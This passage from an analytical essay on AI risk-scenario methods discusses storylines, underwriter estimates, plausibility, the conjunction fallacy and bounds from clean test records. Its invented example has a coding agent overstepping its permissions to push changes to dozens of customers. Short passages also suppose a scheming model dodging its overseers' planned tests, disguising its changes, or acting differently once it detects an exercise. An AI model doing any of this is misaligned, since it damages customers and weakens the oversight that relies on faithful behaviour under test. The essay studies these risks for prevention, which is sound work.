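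AI analysts have nothing as reliable. No known law relates an agent's capability to how often it will exceed its permissions, and a writer can make almost any behaviour sound consistent by saying that the agent thought it was helping. For human adversaries, the nearest substitute is Shell's method of asking what each party stands to gain. This works reasonably well for a criminal who wants money, but less well for an agent whose motives nobody has established. Unlike floods, criminals can also respond to the storyline itself. If they learn that a company has prepared for weekend attacks, they can attack on a weekday.

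The argument's last claim is that people respond more readily to an event they can picture than to a statistic. Shepherd and colleagues draw their main evidence from New York. A 1995 report identified the parts of the city's transport system that a hurricane could flood, and later studies simulated particular storms. The city nevertheless opened a $550 million subway station in 2009 without substantial flood defences, next to an old station that the report had identified as high-risk. Hurricane Sandy flooded the new station, which did not reopen until 2017. But the same studies helped the transit authority prepare for the storm. Staff removed signal equipment from the tunnels beforehand, and most of the network was running again within a week. Shepherd and colleagues think the recovery could otherwise have taken a month.

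They conclude that storylines are more likely to prompt cheap preparations than expensive ones. This is plausible and fits Shell's experience. But New York is only one city, and nobody knows what its officials would have done with statistics alone. Vivid stories can also persuade people to prepare for the wrong event.

On balance, the argument gives AI developers good reason to write storylines about systems whose engineering they understand, but less reason to trust storylines that depend on a model's goals, because they have so little to check those storylines against.

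### The definition in *Dark Speculation*

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard for stories about AI catastrophes. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those known to "God alone". Writing a narrative moves an event from the third category to the second. Under the proposal, one group would write the narratives and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate likelihoods and losses, which would then go into a running estimate of total risk. The separation is meant to let the underwriters treat a frightening story with scepticism.

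Carpenter and colleagues call each story a loss-inducing catastrophic AI narrative. It has these elements:

- actors, who may be people, machines or nature;
- actions, taken by people, by machines or by both together, or caused by natural forces;
- a series of stages, each with several possible happenings, of which the narrative selects one;
- links that record which actor and which action led from one happening to the next;
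- context, meaning the relevant details of each happening.

Each link runs forward in time between two events that share an actor, and the writer may not skip anything that actor did in between. In the coding agent case, a writer could not jump from the criminal's request to forty damaged firms without describing the agent's steps. Carpenter and colleagues say this rule ensures that no relevant event is missing. That claim seems too strong, since the rule can only expose gaps between events the writer has already thought of.

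They also define a counterfactual version, in which the catastrophe must depend on something that a person or a machine did earlier. Let ρ be 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. In simplified form, for a catastrophe θ* there must be an earlier human or machine action a, and an alternative action ã, such that:

ρ(θ*) = 1 only if ρ(a) = 1, and ρ(ã) = 1 implies ρ(θ*) = 0

The definition requires that the catastrophe would not have happened without action a, and would not have happened if someone had taken the alternative ã instead. An attacker's decision not to attack would satisfy this condition, but it doesn't help anyone else prevent the loss. Carpenter and colleagues therefore add a "Mitigator", a person or organisation that wants to reduce the loss and can bring about the alternative. This is the most useful part of the definition for a developer, because it requires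 the story to include at least one point where someone who wanted to reduce the loss could have acted.

The scenarios' level of detail is modelled on an exercise in terrorism insurance. The US Treasury runs a programme that shares insurers' losses from terrorism, and every year it asks them to estimate what an invented attack would cost them. The scenario has been new each year (U.S. Treasury, 2026). The aim, according to a U.S. Treasury notice, is to estimate the "potential impact upon the Program" of hypothetical attacks.

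In the case that Carpenter and colleagues quote, a car bomb spreads radioactive material in central Atlanta. The Treasury specifies the street corner and its coordinates, the date and hour, the size of the bomb, the wind, the neighbourhoods that the material would reach, and which medical costs to assume. It asks insurers to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims, but not the likelihood of the attack. Because the details are fixed, insurers can check the affected area against their own lists of policies, and their answers should be comparable.

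The case is much better as a guide to precision than as a narrative. It begins with the explosion and does not mention who planned the attack, why, or what might have stopped them. Carpenter and colleagues list five events in it and admit that they are not in proper sequence. They also leave open how much detail an underwriter needs. The Treasury's version may well be enough for estimating losses but would be of little use to anyone trying to prevent them.

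Their own example, in which a terrorist uses an AI system to prepare a chemical attack on a subway, does present events in order. They attach responses to particular steps, such as security checks at laboratories after a suspicious request to the system. However, the AI system does what the terrorist asks, so the example shows how to write about misuse but gives little guidance on technical failure.

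### The coding agent, hour by hour

The coding-agent case would look quite different if it met this standard. Every detail in the following version is invented. The company has 60 customers, and its agent can update six of them an hour.

| When | What happens, and why | What could have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 16:00 | An engineer switches off all the alerts, because moving a database would set off hundreds of false alarms | The engineer switches off only the database alerts |
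| Friday, 18:00 | The move overruns, and the engineer goes home without telling the duty engineer that the alerts are off | The engineer leaves a note |
| Saturday, 01:00 | A criminal uses a stolen account to request a harmful change, at an hour when that customer's staff are asleep | The company holds night-time requests until the customer confirms them by telephone |
| Saturday, 01:20 | The agent installs the change for that customer, because the request looks routine | The agent refuses |
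| Saturday, 01:30 | The agent finds that the other 59 customers have an older version of the same component, takes this for a fault and begins updating them | The agent's credentials open only one customer's software, so it cannot continue |
| Saturday, 07:30 | A customer telephones to complain, and the duty engineer starts to investigate | Working alerts notify the duty engineer at 01:30 |
| Saturday, 08:30 | The duty engineer stops the updates | The duty engineer has a single control that stops the agent at once |

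By 08:30 the agent has been updating other customers for seven hours and has damaged 42 of them, in addition to the first. If the alerts had been on and the duty engineer had taken an hour to respond, the agent would have damaged six of the others. If its credentials had been limited to one customer, it would have damaged none of them.

The event tree for this case had a branch in which the alerts worked and stopped the spread. The timeline shows that outcomes within this branch differ depending on how quickly somebody responds. If the duty engineer slept through the alert for three hours and then took another hour to stop the agent, 24 other firms would suffer damage even though the alerts worked. A company that read only the tree might spend money on more reliable alerts when it needed someone awake at night.

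The fix also depends on why the criminal attacks at that hour. In this version, the criminal chooses it because the customer's staff are asleep, and the alerts are off by coincidence. But if the company announces its database moves publicly, a criminal could learn to attack during them. The company would then have to keep some alerts on during every move, however rare the moves were.

Both misuse and technical failure are easy to find in the table. The misuse begins at 01:00 on Saturday, while the technical failures begin on Thursday and continue with the agent's overreach. But the definition handles some failures badly because it is built around actions. If nobody had written an alert for changes that cross from one customer to another, there would be no action to list, and the gap would end up in the context, where readers could easily overlook it. A writer can avoid this by stating who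 could have written the alert and when.

### Exercises and machine-written drafts

Whoever writes a narrative knows how it ends, and may make the attacker and the defenders behave in ways that lead to that ending. One remedy is a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an event as it unfolds. Another is a wargame, in which some participants play opponents who are trying to win. Carpenter and colleagues explicitly allow the narrator to be a group of players in a wargame.

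Shepherd and colleagues suggest a simple card exercise for people who run infrastructure. Each card describes a weather event, and the whole deck forms a storyline. The participants turn over one card at a time, without knowing which cards are still to come, and discuss what the event would do to their systems, how damage elsewhere would affect them, and what they could do about it. At the end, a facilitator asks which events or combinations mattered most and would be expensive to guard against.

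The coding-agent company could use the same format. One card might say that the database move has overrun, and another that a customer has asked for an urgent change. The person playing the duty engineer would not know that the request was malicious, and might not think to ask whether the alerts were back on.

It is less obvious who should play the agent. A human player would probably give it human motives, such as impatience or a wish to please. The players could instead send requests to the real agent in a sandbox, though it might behave differently if it detected that it was in an exercise.

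Carpenter and colleagues also expect language models to write some of the narratives, alone or with people. A model could draft a story for each of the 30 combinations in the coding-agent grid within hours. But Carpenter and colleagues warn that scenario writers tend to favour events that resemble familiar ones, or risks that their own community understands best. Language models learn from existing writing, so they seem likely to do the same. Carlucci and colleagues, who had language models suggest some of their scenarios, worried about a similar effect.

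Carpenter and colleagues also point out that a misaligned model could avoid the harmful acts its overseers have prepared for and choose ones that nobody has imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret from models that may be misaligned. This is difficult if AI systems write the scenarios, unless the developer uses an older or weaker model that it has more reason to trust. Secrecy would also make it harder for companies to learn from one another's scenarios.

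None of these proposals includes evidence that exercises or language models find pathways that experienced analysts miss. Shepherd and colleagues describe how the card game could work but report no trial of it. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of their process either, and say the best way to find out whether it has value is to try it. Their mathematics cannot show whether it does, because they assume that analysts who do not speculate will never estimate an imagined risk better than those who do.

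In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Having a language model made little difference to the teams' ability to plan one. The exercise tested how much the models of the time helped attackers, and did not compare the pathways the teams found with those analysts had already identified.

A fair trial would not be hard to design. One group of engineers could work from the fault tree and the grid, a second could play the game, and a third could edit drafts from a language model. All three would work for the same number of hours, because engineers who spent another week with the grid might find just as many new pathways as those using the other methods. The organisers would remove every pathway already in the tree or the grid. Outside engineers would then judge which of the remaining pathways could happen,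 without knowing which group had produced them.

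## Plausibility, probability and added detail

The outside engineers in that trial would have to decide which pathways "could happen". One might accept any pathway that breaks no law of physics, while another might accept only those worth spending money on. "Plausible" is ambiguous in the same way. British officials look for the worst plausible version of a risk, and bank regulators look for a recession that is "severe but plausible", but neither phrase makes clear which test a scenario has to pass.

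### Four meanings of one word

A scenario can be plausible in at least four senses:

- open: nothing people know rules it out;
- coherent: each event gives a believable cause for the next;
- precedented: every step has happened before, somewhere;
- actionable: it is probable enough, given the damage, to justify doing something about it.

Adding one event to the coding-agent timeline shows how plausibility and probability diverge. With the alerts off, the duty engineer learned of the damage only because a customer telephoned at 07:30. If the telephone network had also failed that morning, nobody could have reached the engineer, and the agent would have updated all 59 other customers by 11:20.

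Nothing rules this scenario out. It is coherent, because the network failure explains why no complaint arrived. It also has precedents, since stolen accounts, silenced alerts, agents that overstep their instructions and failed telephone networks are all on record.

In the event tree, each malicious request had a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging many firms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of such a request in a given year is 0.2 and the chance that the telephones are out is 0.005. The product of the three probabilities is 1 in 10 million. If the damage would be $50 million, the average loss is $5 a year, which is too little to justify buying a satellite telephone, so the scenario fails the last test although it passes the other three.

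Without the telephone failure, the chance is 1 in 50,000. If the damage is about the same, the average loss is $1,000 a year, and a cheap repair such as narrower credentials may be worthwhile. A company that a single event would bankrupt might reasonably pay more than the average loss. Kaplan and Garrick refused to multiply probability by consequence for the same reason. Whether a scenario is actionable depends on what the action costs, so a writer who calls a scenario plausible in this sense should name the decision it bears on.

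A scenario can also be actionable without a precedent. A company might sensibly pay to test whether its agent disguises the changes it makes, even if no one has yet caught an agent doing so.

### Consistency with what people know

Philosophers of climate science have studied what makes a scenario an open possibility. The economist Frank Knight distinguished certainty, risk (where people can state probabilities) and uncertainty (where they can't). Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues that nobody can reliably assign probabilities to the behaviour of many systems, including the climate, so forecasters need a method for establishing what is possible. This approach, like the storylines of climate science, starts without probabilities.

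According to *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav, 2023), Betz defines a claim as possible if and only if it is logically consistent with what is known. The climate scientist Curry (2019) explains that Betz separates verified possibilities from unverified ones. A possibility is verified once somebody has shown that it is consistent with current knowledge, and unverified if nobody has shown this or refuted the claim.

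The possibility that the coding agent spreads a change to other customers is verified if engineers have watched the same agent do so in a faithful copy of the system. The possibility that it searches for credentials nobody gave it is unverified if nobody has checked. The possibility that it erases backup tapes in a locked cupboard is refuted, unless a machine can load the tapes.

*Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) describes two mistakes that this sorting helps to prevent. One is to treat everything outside the verified range as impossible. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took its range of future sea levels entirely from climate models, although the models left out a key process in the melting of polar ice. The other mistake is to refute every proposed version of an event and conclude that the event can't happen. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened,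 its safety group argued that no consistent physical theory allowed the collider to make stable black holes that would swallow the Earth. Betz presumes the collider is safe, but points out that physicists may not have thought of such a theory yet.

The obvious objection is that almost anything then counts as possible, and the less people know, the more counts. Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* gives the example of a six-year-old who wonders whether the child next door has hacked an offline Minecraft world, plays in it while the family is asleep and the computer is off, and puts it back as it was whenever anyone looks. Nothing the six-year-old knows about hacking rules this out. Anyone who took every such idea seriously would have too many to consider, and most would be about things that could never happen.

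This objection applies to the common reading of the test, under which a claim counts as possible until somebody refutes it, so nearly every claim passes. Betz instead requires anyone who asserts a possibility to show that it is consistent with everything known. Katzav finds this too demanding, because even the most thorough climate study can check a prediction against only part of what scientists know. Almost no claim would therefore pass Betz's version of the test.

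Katzav's own proposal lies between them. It counts a claim as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the basic way things are in its domain. Establishing this requires showing that something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could bring the event about. For example, simple models from the 1970s and 1980s addressed whether carbon dioxide emissions would delay the next ice age, but on Katzav's account scientists established the delay as a possibility only later, when models that represented the climate system in three dimensions and over time began to produce it.

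This seems about right for the engineering in an AI scenario. People know how credentials work, so they can show how a change would get from one customer to the next. It helps less with a model's motives. Nobody has approximate knowledge of the mechanisms that might lead an agent to conceal its work, so a story about concealment would often count as ignorance rather than possibility. A developer that had never investigated could use this as an excuse.

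Katzav accounts for such cases by allowing partial possibilities. Some of these deserve no attention, some deserve research but no practical response yet, and for others it is unclear whether anyone should act. An untested suspicion about an agent's motives belongs in the second group. The philosopher Hopster reports that writers on the precautionary principle agree that precaution is warranted only against realistic possibilities. But a sandbox test takes so few resources that it hardly needs the same justification as withdrawing a product.

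Giving doubtful cases a low probability can hide how little is known about them. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who puts a coin at 50:50 after a hundred flips with a pundit who gives the same odds for a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Only the statistician's odds are based on evidence. Katzav makes the same point about rare events. Geologists know that supervolcanoes erupt, and roughly how rarely, so a low probability is reasonable. Glaciologists do not yet know whether collapsing Antarctic ice cliffs could raise the sea substantially by 2100, and a low probability would hide that.

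Possibility theory, the mathematics behind this approach, gives each claim a degree of possibility Π from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). Probabilities of separate events add up, but possibilities do not:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

It follows that if five climate models with shared assumptions all produce the same result, that result is no more possible than if only one had produced it. The same should hold when a language model drafts ten stories about the coding agent and a stolen account appears in all ten.

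Some researchers translate degrees of possibility back into upper limits on probability. Le Cozannet and colleagues did this for sea levels, assigning a degree of possibility of at most 0.34 to a rise of more than 0.98 metres by 2100. Katzav objects that anyone who accepts a probability of "up to 34 per cent" accepts that it may be 34 per cent, which is too high to ignore. A company that writes "at most 1 per cent" beside an untested behaviour has a similar problem, since it needs evidence for that limit.

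The formal theory treats all full possibilities as equal, a serious limit that Katzav partly concedes. If a company has 30 possible combinations and money for only two repairs, the theory doesn't help it choose which two to make. Someone then has to judge which combinations are more likely, and detailed scenarios make this surprisingly hard.

### Why a longer story can seem likelier

Two events together can never be more probable than either of them alone. This is the conjunction rule, and it follows from how probabilities combine:

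P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Adding a condition to a scenario lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, because the probability of the new condition, given the others, is at most 1. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is about 35 per cent.

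Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people's judgments often break this rule. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 per cent chose the second option.

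Their experiment with forecasters is closer to risk analysis. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the two events together. The combined event was rated more than three times as likely, even though it was only one of the ways the suspension could happen.

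Tversky and Kahneman explain such results partly by resemblance, since a conjunction can fit people's picture of a person or situation better than one of its parts does. Specific cases can also be easier to imagine than general ones. Forecasters who read about an invasion have a reason for the break in relations, while those who read only about the break must think of one themselves.

Other psychologists dispute how much of this is bad reasoning. People make the error much less often when a question asks "how many out of 100" instead of "how probable", an effect that Tversky and Kahneman first described. Critics argue that in conversation "probable" can mean something like "believable", and that people who answer in that sense have made no mistake. In *On the Reality of the Conjunction Fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) tried to avoid the word by letting people bet on the outcomes,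 and many still preferred the conjunction.

The argument about meaning matters for risk scenarios because added detail often makes a story more coherent. In the coding-agent timeline, the overrunning database move explains why the alerts are off on a Saturday. A reader who finds the longer version more plausible in this sense is right, and is mistaken only if they then treat it as more probable. The forecasters in Istanbul are harder to excuse because they gave percentages and do so professionally. But each forecaster saw only one version of the event, so none could notice the inconsistency.

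An underwriter in Carpenter and colleagues' scheme would also see only one version. A simple precaution would be to show the short version first. The underwriter would estimate how often a harmful change spreads to many customers, then what share of those cases involves a stolen account, and then what share of that subset happens while the alerts are off. The estimate for the full story could then never exceed the estimate for the short one.

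### Branches nobody drew

People also make the opposite error of giving too little weight to what a description leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for causes such as the battery, fuel system and ignition, and a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram put about 8 per cent of failures in the last branch. Another group saw the diagram with three of the main branches removed. To allow fully for the missing causes, this group should have put about 47 per cent of failures under "all other problems", but it put 14 per cent there. Experienced mechanics made the same error.

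Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, proposed a more charitable explanation for part of this. Someone who finds no ignition branch may still remember ignition faults but count them under a similar remaining branch. This is only mildly reassuring for a risk analyst, because the faults are then listed under the wrong heading and matched with the wrong repair.

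Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people judge an event more probable when its description lists sub-cases. In their study, students put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58 per cent on average. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 per cent, closer to the true share of about 92 per cent. For unnatural causes, naming accidents and homicide raised the total from 32 to 53 per cent, further from the true share of about 8 per cent.

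A longer list of AI accidents may move a reader's estimate of their total probability closer to the truth or further from it, and nobody can tell which without knowing the true rate. *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) also found that naming unusual sub-cases can lower the estimate. A developer that illustrates cyber risk with three unusual attacks might leave readers less worried than if it had given no examples.

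Together, these experiments suggest that a report with one vivid scenario can lead readers to overestimate the probability of that scenario and give too little thought to everything else. A reader shown only how the criminal could harm the coding agent's customers will probably underestimate the risk that the agent harms them by spreading a bug of its own.

Analysts who use Kaplan and Garrick's extra category for scenarios nobody has thought of still have to decide how much probability to put in it. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, warns that they will tend to put in too little. As new scenarios come to light, analysts then have to lower the probabilities of the known ones to make room, which may lead policymakers to stop paying attention to a serious risk.

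Derbyshire would use a measure devised by the economist G. L. S. Shackle, which records how surprised someone would be by each event. Degrees of surprise do not have to add up to a fixed total, so a new scenario can be added without changing the ratings of the existing ones. Like possibility theory, however, the measure does not help a company choose between two repairs that address equally unsurprising events.

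### One case or a class of cases

Writers of detailed scenarios have a good reply to the conjunction rule, which is that each story is an example and readers should judge the class it represents, as with Kaplan and Garrick's "pipe break". A writer who describes a criminal striking at 01:00 on a Saturday at a company with 60 customers isn't predicting those exact details. An attack at a random time has less than a 1 per cent chance of falling in that hour of the 168-hour week, but if staff work for 40 of those hours, it has a 76 per cent chance of falling when the office is empty.

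The reply works only if the writer states the limits of the class. One way to find them is to choose an outcome, then change the details one at a time and check whether the outcome still occurs.

Suppose the outcome is damage to more than 20 other customers. The agent updates six an hour, so it has to run for more than three hours and twenty minutes. The details then sort themselves as follows:

| Detail in the story | May it vary? |
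|---|---|
| How the criminal got the password | Freely |
| Number of customers | Yes, as long as there are more than 20 others |
| Time until somebody stops the agent | Yes, as long as it exceeds 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Reason for the delay | Freely |
| Credentials that open every customer's software | No, unless the agent can obtain others |

The delay can have any cause. The alerts may be silent, or the duty engineer may be asleep or ill or have a dead telephone. The scenario with the failed telephone network was far too improbable to act on by itself, but the assessment changes when all causes of delay are counted. If the alerts are off 2 per cent of the time, silent alerts always cause too long a delay, and the engineer responds too late for any reason 5 per cent of the time when the alerts are on, then the chance of too long a delay is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069. The chance that a criminal's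 change starts to spread in a given year is 0.001 (0.2 for a request, 0.1 for its acceptance and 0.05 for the spread, multiplied together). The chance of both is about 1 in 14,500, or 690 times the chance of the specimen.

A different repair also becomes the better one. A rule that halts the agent once it has changed five customers' software without a person's approval would help with every case in the class, while a satellite telephone would help with only one.

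However, the class can be drawn too widely. "An AI agent damages somebody's software" is close to certain, but it is too general to show what needs fixing. A writer could also cite the wide class whenever a critic questions the probability, then return to the specimen when the critic asks what to fix. Stating the limits of the class in advance prevents this. Carpenter and colleagues note that classes must not overlap if analysts want to add up their probabilities. An event in which the alerts were off and the engineer was also asleep should count only once.

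A single scenario may also represent its class badly. Betz criticises the German electricity regulator for planning the grid around four scenarios, two of them extreme, that were supposed to cover the whole range. When many things can vary at once, a plan that copes with all four may still fail somewhere between them. For the coding agent, delays close to the limit, such as three and four hours, would be worth testing as well as the dramatic one of seven.

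In a combined scenario, the same detail can be incidental to the technical failure but essential to the misuse, so a writer has to test it against both. If an ordinary bug causes a harmful change, for example, the change could happen on any day of the week. A criminal making that change may prefer a weekend, because staff will be slow to respond.

### Pathways without a single story

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) examines several pathways to the most extreme outcomes rather than offering one detailed account. These outcomes are human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human influence over the future. The pathways can start with a misaligned system, harmful human use, failures inside organisations or competition to deploy AI, so the behaviour of a single rogue machine could not represent them all.

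They object in particular to the popular story in which a machine becomes conscious, turns against its creators and decides to destroy humanity. A system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, so the story includes assumptions it doesn't need. By the conjunction rule, removing an unnecessary assumption can raise a scenario's probability but not lower it. Removing these assumptions also stops readers from dismissing the danger because they find conscious machines implausible.

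They set out a chain of steps rather than a story: a hazardous pathway has real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, what matters is not preserved or recovered, and the loss becomes permanent. They insist that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not automatically support the others. This is a useful correction to the precedented sense of "plausible", in which evidence that each step has happened separately can be mistaken for evidence that the whole sequence has happened. They do not estimate the probability of extinction.

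A chain like this describes a class from the start, so it avoids most of the problems with specimens. But readers can easily accept a link such as "intervention fails" without considering what would have to happen for it to fail. In the coding-agent timeline, intervention fails because an engineer went home without leaving a note, which is a problem a company can address. Someone reading only the general chain would have no reason to think of the note. The chain also has a conjunction problem, since every link adds a condition, although an analyst can see the links and question them one by one.

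Their complaint about the hostile machine applies only to details that the harm does not depend on, and identifying those takes some care. The coding agent would harm the same 42 customers whether it acted by mistake or on purpose, but without knowing its motive, a writer could not say which repair would work.

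## Estimating likelihood without a record of events

If the company that runs the coding agent has never seen a harmful change spread to many customers, it cannot calculate how often such changes spread. It can work out how high the rate could be before a record with no such events would be surprising.

### What a clean record can show

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For small p it is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. If the company sends its agent 1,000 malicious requests in tests and sees no widespread damage, the upper bound on the risk is about 0.3 per cent per request. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tests with no such damage.

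For events that happen over time, n is the number of years. Five years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of up to 3/5, or 0.6 a year, which is one every 20 months. Few people expect catastrophes that often, so the record rules out almost no one's estimate.

The usual estimate of a rate, the number of events divided by the number of years, does even worse because it is zero when there are no events. In the version that Carpenter and colleagues use, the variance of the estimate (a measure of its uncertainty) is the estimated rate divided by the number of years, so it is also zero. An analyst who applied both formulas to an empty record would report with certainty that there is no risk.

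The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent and carry the same risk, which is often untrue of tests of an AI system. Suppose the company runs 10,000 malicious requests in a single day and sees no widespread damage, which gives a bound of 0.03 per cent. All the tests ran on that day's software, and the faulty update that removes both the permission limit and the alerts is in place only 1 per cent of the time. On a day without it, 10,000 tests have a 37 per cent chance of showing no widespread damage. The company therefore has about a 36 per cent chance of announcing a bound of 0.03 per cent when the long-run risk is 0.11 per cent, although a 95 per cent bound should be wrong no more than 5 per cent of the time.

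Changes to the model make likelihood even harder to estimate. A company that replaces its model every four months never collects more than four months of trials on any one of them. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Uses change as well, and a long clean record of routine maintenance is weak evidence about an agent that has just gained access to customers' payment systems.

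An analyst can count old trials at a reduced weight. If 30,000 clean tests on the previous model each count for a tenth of a test on the new one, they are worth 3,000, and the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. But the statistics don't justify choosing a tenth over a half or a hundredth.

### When only the separate rates are known

The company probably knows more about the parts of the scenario than about the whole. Suppose it has measured, in separate exercises, that the agent accepts 10 per cent of malicious requests, that it exceeds its permissions 5 per cent of the time and that its alerts fail 2 per cent of the time. The chance of all three happening on the same occasion is at most 2 per cent, the smallest of the three rates. It would be that high if the alerts failed only when the agent had accepted a malicious request and was exceeding its permissions, and zero if they failed only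 when the agent was behaving properly.

Assuming that the barriers fail independently gives 0.0001, which is close to the bottom of this range, and the top is 200 times as high. Multiplying the failure rates would be valid if the company had measured each one only among cases that had got past the previous barrier, but few companies keep records that way.

Measuring how often even one pair of failures occurs together can greatly lower the ceiling on the probability of all three. If tests showed that the alerts are down and the agent exceeds its permissions, both at once, in at most 0.2 per cent of cases, that ceiling would fall from 0.02 to 0.002.

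Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas for such problems. A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. Each value between 0 and 0.02 corresponds to some copula, so without evidence about how the failures coincide, choosing a copula amounts to choosing the value. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the right one can be difficult.

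### The dispute over numbers

Given a range this wide, some researchers would still publish an estimate and others would publish none.

Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs. If the coding-agent company can afford only one of two repairs, two well-written scenarios will show that both repairs work, but not which to choose. Whichever it chooses, it acts as if one event were more likely or more damaging than the other. Writing the estimate down lets other people challenge it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the same organisation, SaferAI, adds that experts who publish figures can find exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may not notice that their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

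Shepherd and other climate scientists who write storylines reply that a number without a basis is misleading. A product of probabilities is only as reliable as its least reliable factor. Suppose the company has good measurements for the agent's acceptance of malicious requests (0.1) and the failure of its alerts (0.02), but has guessed the 0.05 for exceeding permissions, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.5. Even if the failures are independent, the product could then range from 2 in a million to 1 in 1,000. A manager who reads "1 in 10,000" in a summary doesn't see that range or that it comes from a guess. A developer that has to stay under a published risk limit also has an incentive to guess low. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise.

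However, many decisions don't need a precise estimate. Suppose a repair costs $500 a year and would prevent $50 million of damage. It pays for itself if the annual chance of the damage is above 1 in 100,000. With the earlier figures, the agent accepts a malicious request in about 2 per cent of years, so the repair is worthwhile if more than 1 in 2,000 accepted requests leads to widespread damage. Assuming the failures are independent, the figure is 1 in 1,000, and a shared cause such as the faulty update would raise it, so the company can justify the repair without knowing the true figure.

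The storyline writers' objection is much stronger when the decision is whether to release a model that might contribute to a catastrophe. Informed people may then disagree about whether the risk exceeds the threshold, and a single number would hide their disagreement.

A ladder that Paté-Cornell drew up in 1996, which Touzet and colleagues reproduce, allows for intermediate answers:

| Level | What the analyst provides |
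|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard |
| 1 | The worst case |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound |
| 3 | A single best estimate |
| 4 | A curve showing the chance of each amount of damage or more |
| 5 | Several such curves, showing how far the evidence or the experts disagree |

The bounds of 3/n and 0.02 belong roughly at level 2. Touzet and colleagues want high-stakes decisions about AI to use the upper levels, which is sensible where the evidence exists. But level 3 is the easiest to misread, so an analyst who cannot reach a higher level may do better to report the upper bound.

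### Storytellers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want one group of people to write stories about possible catastrophes and another group, the underwriters, to make numerical estimates based on them. These estimates would go into a running total of risk.

In the mathematics behind this proposal, overall risk is the sum of the risks from observed, imagined and unimagined events. Nobody can estimate the risk from unimagined events, so the running total leaves it out.

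For each kind of event, the average annual loss is λξ, where λ is the expected number of events per year and ξ is the mean loss per event. Analysts take both figures from records if that kind of event has happened before, and from underwriters if it has not.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimate with that of an analyst who does not speculate, and who notices an imagined risk only with probability π. On average, this analyst counts πλξ instead of λξ. The error is:

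πλξ − λξ = (π − 1)λξ

Suppose the underwriters expect a certain AI-assisted attack on power grids once a century (λ = 0.01), with a mean loss of $50 billion. Their average annual loss is then $0.5 billion. An analyst with a one-in-five chance of noticing the risk (π = 0.2) counts only $0.1 billion on average, so the error is (0.2 − 1) × 0.01 × $50 billion = −$0.4 billion a year. If π rises to 0.6, the shortfall halves to $0.2 billion. For this reason, Carpenter and colleagues expect speculation to be most valuable in its early rounds.

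However, the formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true average loss. If the attack would really happen once in a thousand years, the true average loss is $0.05 billion a year. The underwriters' estimate is then $0.45 billion too high, while that of the analyst who barely thought about the risk is only $0.05 billion too high. The formula still gives a shortfall of $0.4 billion.

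Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about the size of a loss, but assume they average zero. Such mistakes make the estimate less certain without pushing it up or down. Real mistakes may well lean in the same direction. If every underwriter has read the same alarming report and estimates 50 per cent too high, the average will also be 50 per cent too high, however many underwriters there are.

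The paper examines inflated estimates separately, because they could lead a regulator to ban a technology needlessly. It argues that calm underwriters would discount the most extreme stories. This may be true of experienced insurers, but it is an assumption of the model.

The loss in any particular year can also be far from the average. In the power-grid example, about 99 years in 100 would have no loss and one would have a loss of around $50 billion, so a government that set aside $0.5 billion a year could be ruined in the first decade. The model assumes that catastrophes occur independently of one another. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this assumption may fit a scheming AI system, which would avoid any pattern its overseers could predict. They accept that real attacks often come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new way to break in.

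Combined scenarios can also be counted twice in the running total. If one group writes stories about misuse and another writes stories about malfunctions, both may submit the coding-agent case.

### Asking experts

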